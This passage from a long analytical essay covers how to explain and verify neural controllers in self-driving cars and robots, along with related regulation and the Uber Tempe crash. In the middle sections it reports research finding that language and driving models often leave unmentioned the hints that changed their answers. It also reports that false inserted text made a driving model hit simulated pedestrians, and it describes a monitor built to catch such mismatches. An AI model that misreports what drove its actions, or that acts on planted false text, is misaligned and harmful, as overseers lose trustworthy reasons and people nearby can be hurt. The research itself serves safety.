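Motzkus and Bernhard also switched off three features that seemed harmful. The model's overall driving score rose from 0.496 to 0.593, and it left the road and collided less often, though it made less progress. The experiment shows that the features affected the driving. But the researchers had chosen them for their influence on the scores, not for any known meaning, so they improved the model without explaining its mistake. They do not think it is feasible to give every feature a clear meaning, and they say that fully understanding how features combine into a decision is still a largely open problem. Neither driving study reports what share of the model's behaviour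 its named features explain.

### What is the robot really following?

Many newer robots use vision-language-action models, which turn camera images and a written instruction into movements. *Not All Features Are Created Equal* (Grant, Zhao and Wang, 2026) describes a robot that puts a can of soup into a basket when told to. If someone moves the basket five centimetres to the left, the robot drops the soup on the floor.

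To test whether a robot model pursues a goal or repeats a memorised movement, researchers recorded its activations during one task and inserted them while it processed a different scene and instruction. A model pursuing a goal should have adapted the movement to the new scene. One model, π0.5, instead followed the old path in 99.6% of 1,968 runs. The effect was much weaker in two other models, at 52.1% and 57.0%, so a finding about one robot model may not hold for another.

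The 99.6% figure calls for some caution because the researchers overwrote every position from which the model computes its movements, at every moment of the run, leaving the model little chance to do anything new. However, other evidence supports their interpretation. They cite tests by Zhou and colleagues in which slightly moving the objects reduced the success rate of two well-known models to zero and that of π0.5 to at most 38%. In the researchers' own experiments with a real robot arm, they replayed a recording after moving the object by 10 to 15 centimetres. The arm released its grip at the old position in all 50 runs, sometimes holding the wrong block and sometimes nothing.

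They also changed the instructions, and the results cast doubt on the most natural explanation of what a robot does, which is that it was told to do it. On one set of tasks, a model succeeded 99.2% of the time with the correct instruction and 96% of the time with none. "It picked up the soup because the operator told it to" would have been a poor explanation there, since the robot would usually have done the same without being told. On another set, where the scene did not make the goal obvious, success fell from 98.8% to 12% without the instruction, so the same explanation would have been largely right.

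Their results also show that features can reproduce a network's activations closely without preserving its behaviour. When they simplified the features of π0.5 by averaging them over each planned movement, the features still reproduced more than 95% of the variation in the activations. But when the robot had to act on this reconstruction, its success rate fell from 89.9% to 3.3%. The missing few per cent contained the information it needed to tell approaching an object from gripping it. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025) applies the randomisation test to automatic scores for how understandable a network's features are, and reports that the scores can be no better for a trained network than for a random one.

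An expert who finds a feature called "pedestrian" inside the car's network still has to switch that feature off in the simulator and see whether the car brakes differently.

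## Can a controller be built so that its reasons can be read?

The pedestrian's expert has so much to investigate because the engineers trained a network and nobody asked for its reasons until after the accident. The engineers could instead have built a controller whose reasons people can read, or proved in advance that it would brake in time. Researchers have tried readable programs, networks that output written reasons for their decisions, and mathematical proof.

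### Rudin's case against explaining black boxes

*Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (Rudin, 2018) makes the best-known argument for readable programs. A black box here is a model that is too complicated for anyone to understand, or that its owner keeps secret. Companies often explain such a model by fitting a second, simpler one to its outputs. Rudin points out that the second model cannot match the first everywhere, because if it did, the company would not need the first. If the two agree 90% of the time, a tenth of the explanations are wrong, and a person who receives an explanation cannot tell whether it is one of the wrong ones.

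Even close agreement does not make an explanation faithful. Rudin's main example is COMPAS, a program that American courts use to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend. The news organisation ProPublica fitted a simple model to it, found that race helped to predict the scores, and claimed that COMPAS relied on race. But age and criminal history are correlated with race in the data, so a model can predict the scores well from race even if COMPAS never uses it.

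Rudin would replace COMPAS with a list of three rules learned from data by a computer. The list predicts an arrest within two years for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three previous offences, and for anyone with more than three. It was about as accurate on records from one Florida county as COMPAS, which needs more than 130 factors entered by hand. If clerks get 1% of the entries wrong, about 73% of forms with 130 entries will contain a mistake, and a defendant is unlikely to find it.

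Rudin found the GDPR inadequate because it requires an explanation rather than an interpretable model, and because in 2018 it was unclear whether the explanation had to be accurate. The Court of Justice has since held that it must be. Rudin proposed banning black boxes for certain high-stakes decisions when an interpretable model performs equally well. A weaker proposal would require companies that introduce a black box to report the accuracy of interpretable methods on the same task.

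Both proposals would suit the lender, but they are harder to apply to a car, because its controller takes pixels as input and no one can write a sensible rule about a single pixel.

### Copying a network into a decision tree

A decision tree is a series of yes-or-no questions about the inputs. Each answer leads to another question or to an action. Trees are easy to follow but hard to train by trial and error. Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama (2018), in *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction*, found that an existing method could not even balance a pole on a moving cart, a standard beginner's problem known as cart-pole. Their algorithm, VIPER, trains a neural network first and then makes a tree copy it:

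1. The network performs the task, and the algorithm records each situation and what the network did.
2. The algorithm trains a tree to predict the network's action from the situation.
3. The tree performs the task. Its mistakes lead it into new situations, and the algorithm records what the network would have done there.
4. The algorithm trains a new tree on everything recorded so far. It repeats the last two steps many times (80 rounds for Pong) and keeps the best tree.

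Step 3 applies the general remedy for causal confusion. This is easier with a network than with a human expert, because the algorithm can query the network as often as needed.

Steps 1 to 4 also describe an older method called DAGGER. VIPER adds a weight, so that situations where a mistake is costly appear more often in the training data:

*w(s) = V(s) − minₐ Q(s, a)*

*Q(s, a)* is the expected total score after taking action *a* in situation *s*, and *V(s)* is the expected total score if the network chooses the action. Suppose the ball in Pong is far away, and moving up, staying or moving down would lead to 10, 10 and 9.9 points. The weight is 10 − 9.9 = 0.1, because the choice of move barely matters. If the ball is about to pass the paddle and the values are 10, 4 and 2, the weight is 10 − 2 = 8. VIPER draws the second situation 80 times as often as the first, so the tree's questions are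 concentrated on situations where a wrong move loses many points. DAGGER needed a tree with 7,967 nodes (questions and actions together) to play Pong perfectly, while VIPER needed 769.

| Task | Nodes in the tree | Tree's score | Network's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cart-pole | 3 | 200 | 200 |
| Simplified Pong | 31 | 250 | 250 |
| Atari Pong | 769 | 21 | 21 |
| Half-cheetah, a simulated running robot | 9,757 | 4,014 | 4,189 |

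Anyone can understand the cart-pole tree, which tests one condition and then pushes left or right. Nobody can take in the Pong tree's 769 nodes at once, but the trees that Bastani and colleagues tried for Pong were at most 16 levels deep, so a patient person could trace any single move. *Interpretable and Editable Programmatic Tree Policies for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) similarly notes that one can always compute the rules that led to an action, but that people cannot work through a deep tree themselves. Such a tree can therefore supply a specific explanation of every action without supplying a usable general one. The trees may be larger than necessary, since *Optimal Decision Tree Policies for Markov Decision Processes* (2023) found that VIPER's trees do not achieve the best possible balance of size and performance. *MAVIPER* (2022) extends VIPER to several agents acting together.

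A decision tree is a faithful explanation only if it is the controller in use. When Bastani and colleagues checked their tree for simplified Pong, they found that the paddle could waver and miss a ball that started near the edge of the screen. The original network did not make this mistake. A company that used the network but showed the court the tree would be describing a different controller, which is Rudin's objection again.

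Cameras are the greater obstacle. VIPER's tree for Pong works from a short list of numbers, such as the ball's position and speed, that other software has extracted from the screen image. *Interpretable and Editable Programmatic Tree Policies* describes later systems that also start from a list of objects, and one called SCoBots that turns a trained network into a set of rules. In a car, the software that produces the list would itself be a neural network. VIPER's results all come from games and simulations.

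A tree would still have helped the pedestrian's expert. If its log had shown "obstacle: none" for the first half second, she would have known at once that the fault was in perception, not in the braking rule. She would then have had to find out why the perception network missed the obstacle.

### Controllers that write down their reasons

A network could instead be trained to produce explanations in words. *Textual Explanations for Self-Driving Vehicles* (2018) distinguishes rationalisations, which justify the car's behaviour after the fact, from introspective explanations, which draw on the system's internal state to report what caused the behaviour. The study's system was designed to produce introspective explanations. One network controlled the car, and another wrote the explanations and was trained to attend to the same parts of the image as the controller.

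This generally brought the explanations closer to the human-written ones. But the people who wrote those had watched the video rather than driven the car, so their explanations were often rationalisations themselves. A network that learns to match them learns what a bystander would find plausible. Sharing attention helps only a little, since Kim and Canny had found that most of the regions a driving network attends to have no real effect on its steering.

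In newer models the text comes before the action and can influence it. *Alpamayo-R1* (2025), from the chip maker NVIDIA, uses images from several cameras and the car's recent motion to write a short reason, such as slowing down for a red light, and then plans a path for about the next six seconds. This required better training data, because in some earlier datasets whoever wrote the reasons could see the whole video, so a reason might cite something that had not happened yet. NVIDIA's labels link each decision to evidence that was visible beforehand.

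Writing reasons improved the driving. On difficult cases the model planned paths up to 12% more accurately than a model that produced only paths, and in simulation the car left the road 35% less often. In August 2026 NVIDIA released a successor, Alpamayo 2 Super, for commercial use, according to 钛媒体's *英伟达发布Alpamayo 2 Super自动驾驶模型，开放商业授权助推Robotaxi规模化部署*, a Chinese news report. Alpamayo 2 Super also produces reasoning along with the path.

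Google DeepMind's *Gemini Robotics 1.5* (2025) does something similar for robots. One model breaks a job such as packing a suitcase into steps, and another turns each step into movements, writing notes to itself like "move the gripper to the left". The developers report that this helps with long tasks and, based on qualitative evidence, that it lets people predict what the robot will do next.

A car has little time to write out its reasoning while driving. Alpamayo-R1 takes 99 milliseconds to get from image to path, and a car at 20 metres per second travels about two metres in that time. NVIDIA's *Running AV Reasoning Models Within Onboard Compute and Latency Limits* (2026) is about fitting newer reasoning models into a car's computer. *Beyond Textual Chain-of-Thought* (2026), a survey, notes that long verbal reasoning is too slow for real-time driving. Developers are therefore looking for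 faster forms of reasoning, which may keep the improvement in driving but lose the faithful record of the car's reasons.

A reason written before the action cannot be tailored to a lawsuit, which is a clear advantage over an explanation produced for one. But the Dutch authority's doubt about language models that explain themselves also applies here, unless the text affects what the car does.

### Does the text affect the driving?

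Researchers first studied this question with language models that reason in writing before they answer. In a 2025 study, Anthropic added hints to multiple-choice questions and looked for cases where a hint had changed the answer. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in its reasoning in only 25% of those cases, and DeepSeek-R1 in 39%, according to *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026). Young repeated the experiment with 12 openly available models and got rates from 39.7% to 89.9%. Training method and model family predicted the rate better than size did. The rates also depend on how the reasoning is judged, since three ways of classifying the same cases gave results almost 13 percentage points apart. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) also found unfaithful reasoning without planted hints, though less of it in models trained to reason at length.

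A driving model allows a more direct test, because researchers can replace its text, keep the images the same, and see whether the path changes. In *VLADriveBench*, Nguyen, Guo and colleagues (2026) did this for Uber in a driving simulator. One model, ORION, seemed faithful at first because its speed usually matched its text. But they found that the text influenced the car through something other than its meaning. A text that made the car slow down had the same effect after they shuffled its words, and repeating the word "depicts" over and over had almost twice the effect.

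Alpamayo 1.5 did respond to the meaning of inserted text. On an empty road, text saying that a car was in the way made the vehicle drive 20 metres less over six seconds. In simulations with a real obstacle, where the inserted text kept claiming that the road was clear, the vehicle hit a pedestrian near the kerb in all four trials and a pedestrian in the middle of the lane in three of four. It always stopped for a parked car that filled the lane. Without the false text, it had stopped for every obstacle in every trial.

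Manalu, Wazir and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals*, tested the same model on recordings of real drives and found a weaker link. Changing the decision in the text moved the planned path only 14% to 19% as far as blanking out the cameras did. The two results are compatible, because an empty road gives the model little information besides the text, and the simulator's images differ from its training images. Nguyen and colleagues call their own figures upper bounds.

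Manalu and colleagues also compared the models' texts with their paths. In 155 scenes Alpamayo 1.5 wrote that it would move left or right, and its path ended on that side in 71, about what chance would produce. The measure probably understates the agreement, because it counts a car that edges left within its lane on a right-hand bend, and so still ends up further right, as contradicting its text. Yu, Feng and Elbaum (2026), in *Drive the Thoughts*, judged the manoeuvre against the scene and found better agreement. They checked 150 of the model's texts by hand and rejected a third, mostly for describing something that was not there. The path followed the text in 74 of the remaining 100.

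The mismatches between text and path may be useful as warnings. When the text was sound, 7 of the 26 paths that departed from it were unsafe, compared with 2 of the 74 that followed it. Yu and colleagues built a monitor that compares the text with the path during the drive. It flagged most of the unsafe cases but also raised many false alarms.

A match between a model's text and its path is weak evidence that the text guided the path. In AutoVLA, another model in Manalu and colleagues' study, the two matched in 187 of 202 scenes, yet deleting the text changed the path more than reversing the text's meaning did. The text and the path apparently both follow from the images, much as the dashboard light and the braking both followed from the pedestrian.

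Understanding the scene is another separate skill. *CausalDriveBench* (Chembu, Rao and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 models with questions such as whether the car would still have driven on if the light had been red. The best model answered 70.6% correctly, and four did worse than chance. Models that answered well were no better than the others at adjusting their paths to the imagined change.

Developers can train for faithfulness. Foutter, Cercola and colleagues (2026), in *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?*, distinguish faithful reasoning from functional reasoning, which improves the driving whether or not it is faithful. In 200 scenes, training the driving model Alpamayo with rewards often improved its paths while its reasoning stayed the same or got worse. They then trained a critic to check each link from the scene through the stated reasons to the path, and rewarded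 a driving model for passing the check. Its faithfulness score was 18% higher than with training for accurate paths alone, and it drove about as well. They also show that passing the check doesn't guarantee faithfulness, because a model can write perfectly consistent reasons and still compute its action without using them.

The pedestrian's expert should therefore test a logged reason, just as she would test a feature called "pedestrian". Suppose the car logged "keep speed, the road is clear" during the fatal half second. She can replace this with "brake for the pedestrian" and run the scene again. If the car now stops in time, the false statement was part of the cause. If it brakes just as late, she can learn little from the log about why it braked late.

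### Proof instead of an explanation

When a car brakes late, people want to know why mostly because they fear it will happen again. A proof that it cannot happen again would partly address that fear, even if nobody could read the network's reasons.

Most neural networks consist of weighted sums followed by a simple function called ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. Take a controller with a single such unit:

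*brake = max(0, v − d/2)*

where *v* is the speed in metres per second and *d* the distance to an obstacle in metres. For any speed of at least 20 and any distance up to 30, the result is at least 20 − 15 = 5. One line of arithmetic covers infinitely many situations, which no amount of testing could do.

With more units, the proof splits into cases because each unit may be on or off. Three hundred units allow 2³⁰⁰ combinations, about 2 followed by 90 zeros. *Toward Scalable Verification for Safety-Critical Deep Networks* (2018) describes this growth as the main obstacle. *Reluplex* (2017) introduced a program that avoids most of this growth while searching for an input that breaks the desired rule. As *DeepSafe* (2017) explains, the program solves the weighted sums first and deals with the ReLUs only as far as necessary, often ignoring many of them. If the search ends without finding such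 an input, the rule holds for every input in the chosen range.

The test case was a prototype of ACAS Xu, a system that advises unmanned aircraft on how to avoid collisions. It consists of 45 networks with 300 ReLU units each, about ten times the size of the largest networks that earlier methods could handle. Each network takes inputs such as the distance, direction and speed of the other aircraft, and scores five pieces of advice, from "clear of conflict" to a strong turn. One proof showed that a network advises a strong right turn if the other aircraft is near and approaching from the left.

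How large a network anyone can verify today depends on the rule being checked. Newer programs have handled image networks with millions of settings, but usually only to prove that a tiny change to one picture leaves the answer the same. Alpamayo 1.5 is much larger, with 10 billion settings. Researchers are still adapting Reluplex itself to image networks, as in *Conv-Reluplex* (2026).

The rule to be proved can also be hard to state mathematically. A rule about aircraft is easy to state because the inputs are distances and angles. A rule that a car brakes for every pedestrian would need a mathematical description of all camera images that contain a pedestrian, and nobody has one. A proof about a network also doesn't cover the machine around it unless someone models the machine too. For cart-pole, Bastani and colleagues used a simplified version of the physics to prove that the pole stays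 up for the first ten time steps.

Readable controllers are much easier to verify. Bastani and colleagues measured how far the situation in Pong could change before the controller chose a different move. For their decision tree, this took under three seconds per situation. For a neural network, the verification tool Reluplex took between 12 seconds and 11 minutes in four cases and timed out on the fifth after an hour. They also found the ball that their tree for simplified Pong could miss, repaired the tree, and proved that it never loses.

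That failed first proof produced something close to an explanation, because it identified a specific situation in which the controller goes wrong, which engineers could replay, understand and fix.

### What readability costs

Rudin argues that readable models are not generally less accurate than black boxes, at least for tables of data with meaningful columns. She calls the supposed trade-off, which engineers often cite to defend black boxes, a myth. In a project to predict failures in New York's electricity grid, the algorithms differed by at most 1%, and being able to read the results helped the team find errors in the data, which improved the predictions by more than that. The three rules that matched COMPAS also support her view. Rudin is an advocate of readable models, and COMPAS is a formula designed by experts rather than a neural network, so matching it proves little about the best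 modern methods. But a lender that claims to need a black box should be able to show how much accuracy it would lose without one.

In control, there is a trade-off between readability and performance, but it is sometimes small. VIPER's tree for Atari Pong only matched its opponent with 31 nodes, but won by 20 points with 127 nodes and by the maximum of 21 with 769. The tree for the running robot scored 4% less than the network and was far too large to read.

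The evidence favours networks for control from camera images. Rudin accepts that deep learning has brought major gains in computer vision, though some interpretability can be built in without losing accuracy. The trees match the networks only when another system first extracts the objects from the image.

Reasons in words often improve performance, so they do not follow this pattern. They helped Alpamayo-R1 plan and Gemini's robots finish long jobs, though *How Foundational Skills Influence VLM-based Embodied Agents* (2026) found that reasoning before acting made two language models worse at precise actions such as alignment. Faithful reasons do carry a safety risk. If the text a car generates controls its driving, people can use the text to understand what the car does, but a false statement that the road is clear can cause it to run someone over. Mistakes in text that has no effect on the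 driving are harmless, but such text explains nothing. Nguyen and colleagues suggest catching false statements before they reach the path planner, or limiting how far the text can override what the cameras show.

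## What do safety regulators already ask for?

The pedestrian in the late-braking example probably cannot demand an explanation under the GDPR, but safety authorities can act without a request from her. They examine a driving system before it goes on the road, make the manufacturer record what the system does, collect crash reports and investigate the worst crashes. They learn something about dangerous behaviour this way, but often not why it happened.

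### Approval before use

In the EU, a national authority must approve a new type of vehicle before the manufacturer can sell it. For vehicles that drive themselves without a driver's supervision, the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022) sets out what the manufacturer must show the authority. The regulation covers vehicles that work within a fixed area or along a fixed route, and automated valet parking. The scheme allows only 1,500 registrations per vehicle type a year. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026) begins to lift that limit, starting with valet parking.

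The manufacturer must explain the system's functions, control strategies and safety measures in a file that the authority keeps for at least ten years after production ends. The manufacturer may keep its confidential hazard analyses and test plans on its premises, but inspectors may read them there. Trade secrecy therefore does not stop the authority from seeing the evidence, whereas CK's data controller used it for years to withhold the logic from her.

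The file must also list every variable the system senses and describe how each one affects its behaviour. Goodman and Flaxman described an adequate explanation in almost the same words. A manufacturer can easily do this for a radar's distance reading, but not for each pixel of a camera image. It could instead list the front camera as one variable and write that the system uses it to detect obstacles. That would be true, but it would not reveal that the car brakes late at dusk.

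Most of the regulation is about safety rather than the reasons for the car's decisions. The manufacturer must show that the system poses no "unreasonable risk", meaning no more risk overall than a human driver in comparable conditions. At up to 60 km/h, the car must avoid hitting a pedestrian who crosses in plain view. It may not weigh human lives by personal characteristics, which seems to rule out crash algorithms that compare pedestrians by age or sex. The authority spot-checks whether the safety argument is "understandable and logical", and tests the vehicle on a track and in traffic.

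A footnote in the regulation suggests a target of one death per ten million hours of operation. No manufacturer could demonstrate this by test driving alone. To be 95% confident of meeting the target, it would need about 30 million hours of driving without a death. That would take 1,500 cars, each driving ten hours a day, five and a half years. Manufacturers therefore rely heavily on simulation, and the regulation requires them to document how closely their simulator matches reality. They must also be able to exactly repeat a simulation that has random elements. The pedestrian's expert needs such a simulator to replay the accident, and a manufacturer that used one to get approval will already have it.

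### The safety case

The United Nations has taken a similar approach. On 24 June 2026 its vehicle standards forum adopted the first global rules for fully driverless systems, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026). UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) says the rules aim to set common safety requirements and a shared method of checking them. The forum had drafted two versions. One was for countries where an authority approves vehicles, as in the EU, and the other also suits countries where manufacturers certify their own, such as the United States.

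The version for approval authorities, draft Regulation No. 185, is not yet in force. The United Nations (2026) notified governments of it on 30 July, and they have six months to object. It will take effect around the end of January 2027 unless more than a fifth of them do.

Both versions depend on a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the system is acceptably safe for a stated use. According to the forum's session reports, reproduced in GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026), the drafts rely more on the safety case, the company's safety management and its monitoring of cars in use than on tests with a pass mark. Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), a law firm's summary of the draft global version, gives some of the general requirements, such as that the system's driving "shall not cause a collision". The draft sets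 no numerical limits. S&P Global's *UN forum adopts global safety framework for automated driving systems* reports that the benchmark is a competent human driver.

In one small part of a safety case, the company might claim that its car stops for pedestrians in poor light. It argues that it has identified the situations in which the car could fail to stop and tested each of them. As evidence, it submits 10,000 simulated crossings, 200 runs on a test track and the records of a trial fleet. An auditor can challenge every step, for instance by asking how many of the simulated crossings took place at dusk with no other car ahead. If none did, the auditor has found the gap that led to the accident in the example.

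The company can make a safety case without knowing why its network produces a given output, which is why safety cases suit neural controllers. A safety case explains why the company believes the car is safe, but not why the car does what it does. Like the expert's experiments in the simulator, it can only cover situations that somebody thought of.

Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires companies to get authorisation before their cars may drive themselves. The government must write safety principles under which these cars will be at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers, and a company must be responsible for how each authorised car drives. The Act left much of the detail to later regulations, and the government has aimed to have the whole system working in the second half of 2027.

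The American road safety agency, NHTSA, asked for public comment on the global version in January 2026. NHTSA's *Proposal for a New United Nations Global Technical Regulation* (2026) lists the submission of a valid safety case among its contents. The law firm Sidley thinks the United States will almost certainly not copy the text into its own law, but that it may influence what American regulators regard as good evidence.

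### Aircraft and the AI Act

The EU Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) has written about explanations in more detail than the road authorities have. Its March 2024 concept paper on machine learning distinguishes the explanations that pilots and air traffic controllers need during the flight from those that engineers and accident investigators need afterwards. Explanations during the flight should come early enough to act on and be short enough to take in. For later explanations, the manufacturer should record enough data to show what the system did and how the crew interacted with it.

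In November 2025 EASA published Notice of Proposed Amendment 2025-07, a formal proposal on trustworthy AI. It covers systems that assist people or work in a team with them, and two kinds of training from data. It does not yet cover systems trained by trial and error, or systems that act without human supervision. A neural controller that learned to fly by trial and error in a simulator and then flew an aircraft without supervision would be outside its scope on both counts. EASA planned a second proposal to adapt the general requirements to particular fields of aviation.

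EASA wrote the proposal partly because the EU's AI Act largely leaves aviation to aviation law. The Act has its own duties for the provider of a high-risk system, normally the company that develops it:

- The system must automatically log events over its lifetime, and the provider must keep the logs under its control for at least six months.
- The instructions must describe the system's accuracy, its limits and foreseeable risks, and, where applicable, any features that help to explain its output.
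- People must be able to oversee the system, which includes interpreting its output correctly, overruling it and stopping it.

The provider must also report serious incidents, normally within 15 days, or within ten if someone may have died because of the system. Even together, these duties do not require an explanation of a particular output. A system must be transparent enough for its user to interpret its output, but the words "where applicable" mean that the provider has to describe only the explanatory features that exist. A log may record what a system produced and when, without recording the cause.

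For cars, aircraft, trains and ships, even these duties do not apply directly. Under Article 2(2), AI that serves as a safety component in such products remains under their own safety laws, and the Commission only has to take the AI Act's requirements into account when it writes new rules under those laws. The legislators had good reason for this, since specialist authorities already approve these products, often under rules agreed worldwide, and a second approval under the AI Act could have duplicated or contradicted the first. The drawback is that drivers and passengers get the AI Act's protections only to the extent that the Commission writes them into vehicle law.

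### What the car must record

New cars in the EU must have an event data recorder, which saves a few seconds of data such as speed and braking around a crash. It was designed around human drivers and hard impacts, and hitting a pedestrian may not slow a heavy car enough to trigger it. GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R160* (2026) summarises an April 2026 proposal to extend recording to collisions with pedestrians and other vulnerable road users, and to take measurements more often.

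Self-driving vehicles also need a separate record of what the driving system did. *Regulatory preparation for ADS approval*, from the British transport research organisation TRL, describes the record's purpose as assessing safety and the causes of incidents. Authorised people must be able to retrieve the data in a standard form, and nobody should be able to tamper with it. According to Sidley, the draft UN rules also require the manufacturer to supply information that helps others interpret the data.

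The European Commission's 2022 regulation requires the system to record events including the start and end of emergency manoeuvres, collisions, failures of the driving system and requests to a remote operator. For each event, the record must contain the date, time, position, software version and, "as appropriate", the reason.

A reason in the log is promising, but for the late-braking car the log would be accurate and still leave out the failure, as an explanation of the car's last command would. It would show that an emergency manoeuvre began because of an obstacle and that a collision followed. It would contain nothing about the half second before the braking, because keeping the speed constant is not an event on the list. The required clock has a resolution of only one second anyway.

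Manufacturers can record far more than this minimum, and usually do while developing a system. But the law does not require them to store what the system detected, how it labelled each object or where it expected that object to go.

### Crash reports

Under the same EU regulation, a manufacturer must tell the authorities "without delay" if a car that is driving itself is in a collision that causes serious damage or leaves someone needing medical help. It has a month to report certain other safety problems and must send a summary report every year. The authorities can ask for the data behind these reports. In the yearly report, the manufacturer must show that the cars perform as safely as they did before approval and explain how it dealt with any new problem, so it has to discuss causes to some extent, though mostly across the whole fleet.

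The United States has no general approval procedure for self-driving systems, so it relies more on reports. Since June 2021, NHTSA has required companies, under a standing order, to report crashes that happen while an automated driving system, or certain kinds of driver assistance, is switched on or shortly after it is switched off. Since a 2025 amendment, they have had five days to report the most serious crashes. Companies must provide facts such as speed, weather, road type and injuries, and describe what happened, but they do not have to establish why the software failed.

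The company also writes the description itself. In October 2023, a robotaxi operated by Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary, hit a woman in San Francisco whom another car had knocked into its path. The robotaxi stopped, then pulled over towards the kerb, dragging her about six metres. Cruise's first report to NHTSA left out the dragging. In November 2024, the company admitted filing a false report and agreed to pay $500,000. Investigators could discover the omission because there was video of the crash, but no video would show whether a company had misdescribed what happened inside a network.

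Britain has tried to prevent this problem with its 2024 Act, which makes it a crime for a company to give false safety information about a self-driving car or to withhold safety information it is required to provide. The penalty is heavier if someone later dies or is seriously injured. The threat should discourage lying, but it doesn't help if the company doesn't know why its car braked late.

### The death in Tempe

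On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car hit and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car was a Volvo that Uber had fitted with an experimental driving system, and an operator sat behind the wheel to take over in an emergency. The US National Transportation Safety Board, an independent federal agency that looks for the causes of accidents, took 20 months to investigate.

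Uber gave the investigators data and video from the whole trip and, at their request, a replay of what the sensors had picked up. They checked Uber's figures for the car's movements against Volvo's own modules and found that the two agreed. NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) reconstructs the last seconds:

| Seconds before impact | Label for Herzberg | Predicted path | What the system did |
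|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None, outside the car's path | Detected her by radar |
| 5.2 | Other (unknown object) | Standing still | Detected her by lidar, a laser sensor, as a new object |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Standing still | Kept going |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane | Kept going |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Vehicle and other, alternating | Standing still or along the next lane | Kept going |
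| 2.6 | Bicycle | Standing still | Kept going |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane | Kept going |
| 1.5 | Other | Standing still, partly in the car's lane | Planned to steer around her |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane | Recognised an emergency and held back the brakes |
| 0.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane | Sounded an alarm and planned to slow down gradually |

The system detected Herzberg in plenty of time but never labelled her a pedestrian. It was not designed to account for people crossing away from a crosswalk. Its label for her also kept changing, and the software discarded an object's past positions whenever the label changed. Each time, it treated Herzberg as a new object with no history of movement, so it could not work out that she was walking steadily towards the car's lane.

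When the software finally detected the danger, it delayed emergency braking for one second. Uber had programmed this delay, called "action suppression", because it worried that false alarms would make the car brake violently when it didn't need to. During that second, the software was supposed to check the hazard while the operator took over, but it did not warn her that the delay had begun. If braking within the system's limits still could not prevent a collision after the delay, the software would only slow the car gradually. Uber had not designed it to brake hard just to make an impact less severe.

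The recorded speeds allow a rough estimate of what the limits meant. When the delay began, the car was travelling at about 19.3 metres per second and had some 22 metres to go. Uber's software would brake at no more than 7 m/s², which requires

*19.3² / (2 × 7) ≈ 27 metres*

to stop. Police calculated that the Volvo itself could brake at about 9 m/s² on that road, which requires about 21 metres. These figures ignore the moment that brakes take to reach full force, so the car might still have hit her, but much more slowly than the recorded 39 miles per hour (63 km/h).

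The investigators also considered what would have happened with different software. Volvo's emergency braking could detect pedestrians, but Uber's system switched it off. Volvo simulated 20 variations of Herzberg's walk with its braking system switched on. The car avoided her in 17 of them and hit her at less than 10 miles per hour in the other three. This is the kind of counterfactual explanation the pedestrian's expert would want, although Volvo ran the test itself and assumed that the sensors worked perfectly. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2019) reported that Uber told the investigators its revised software would have started braking more than four seconds before the impact. Among other changes, Uber had stopped discarding past positions and allowed full braking to soften a crash.

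The NTSB nevertheless named the operator, who had been looking at her phone, as the "probable cause". She glanced down about six seconds before the impact and looked up one second before it. The NTSB also blamed Uber's poor safety culture, including its weak risk assessment and poor supervision of operators, along with Arizona's lax oversight and Herzberg's decision to cross where she did. No analysis of the software could have identified all of these causes. An injured person may well care more about a company's decision to switch off a working safety system than about how a network classified her.

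The investigation was still a limited source of explanations for victims. The board does not determine liability, and a federal statute bars its reports from evidence in civil claims for damages. Its recommendations are also not binding. It asked NHTSA, the road safety agency, to require a safety self-assessment from companies that test self-driving systems, and the agency replied in March 2020 (NHTSA, 2020). But according to Sidley, the US still had no federal regulation of such systems comparable to the EU's in early 2026. Britain's 2024 Act creates inspectors who, like the board, find causes without assigning blame.

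### If there had been no labels

The investigators could explain the crash because Uber had built its system in stages and recorded the results each stage passed to the next. One stage detected and labelled objects, another predicted their paths, and another planned the car's movements. The worst mistakes were also in rules that people had written, such as discarding an object's past positions and delaying braking for a second, so Uber's engineers could say what the rules were for.

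A single network that turns camera images directly into steering and braking has no such stages. Investigators would have had only the images, the commands and perhaps the network's activations, so the table would have lacked its two middle columns. They could still have seen that the car did not brake, but not that the software kept discarding Herzberg's earlier positions. If the network had learned to brake late, no engineer would have chosen that delay or given it a name like "action suppression". The investigators would have needed a simulator, like the pedestrian's expert.

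Labels or written reasons from such a network would have helped only if they affected the driving. In Tempe the labels did affect it, because the system was designed to use them when predicting paths.

Even for a system built in stages, the records give only a partial explanation. The table shows that the software classified Herzberg as a vehicle, then as an unknown object, then as a bicycle, but it doesn't show what in the sensor data led to each label.

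### Incidents with AI agents

General-purpose AI models can also act as agents that run programs, browse websites and use other people's accounts. These agents don't need an authority's approval the way cars do, so incident reports matter more.

The AI Act requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents. They can show that they comply by following a code of practice published in July 2025. Companies that sign it must send a first report within two days if a model has seriously disrupted critical infrastructure, five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten days for a death and 15 days for other serious harm. The report should describe the chain of events and analyse the root cause, including the outputs that led to the harm and the factors that contributed to them, such as inputs and failed safeguards. This requires more explanation than the American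 crash form, but it still mostly covers the model's inputs and outputs, and a company could complete it without knowing why the model responded as it did.

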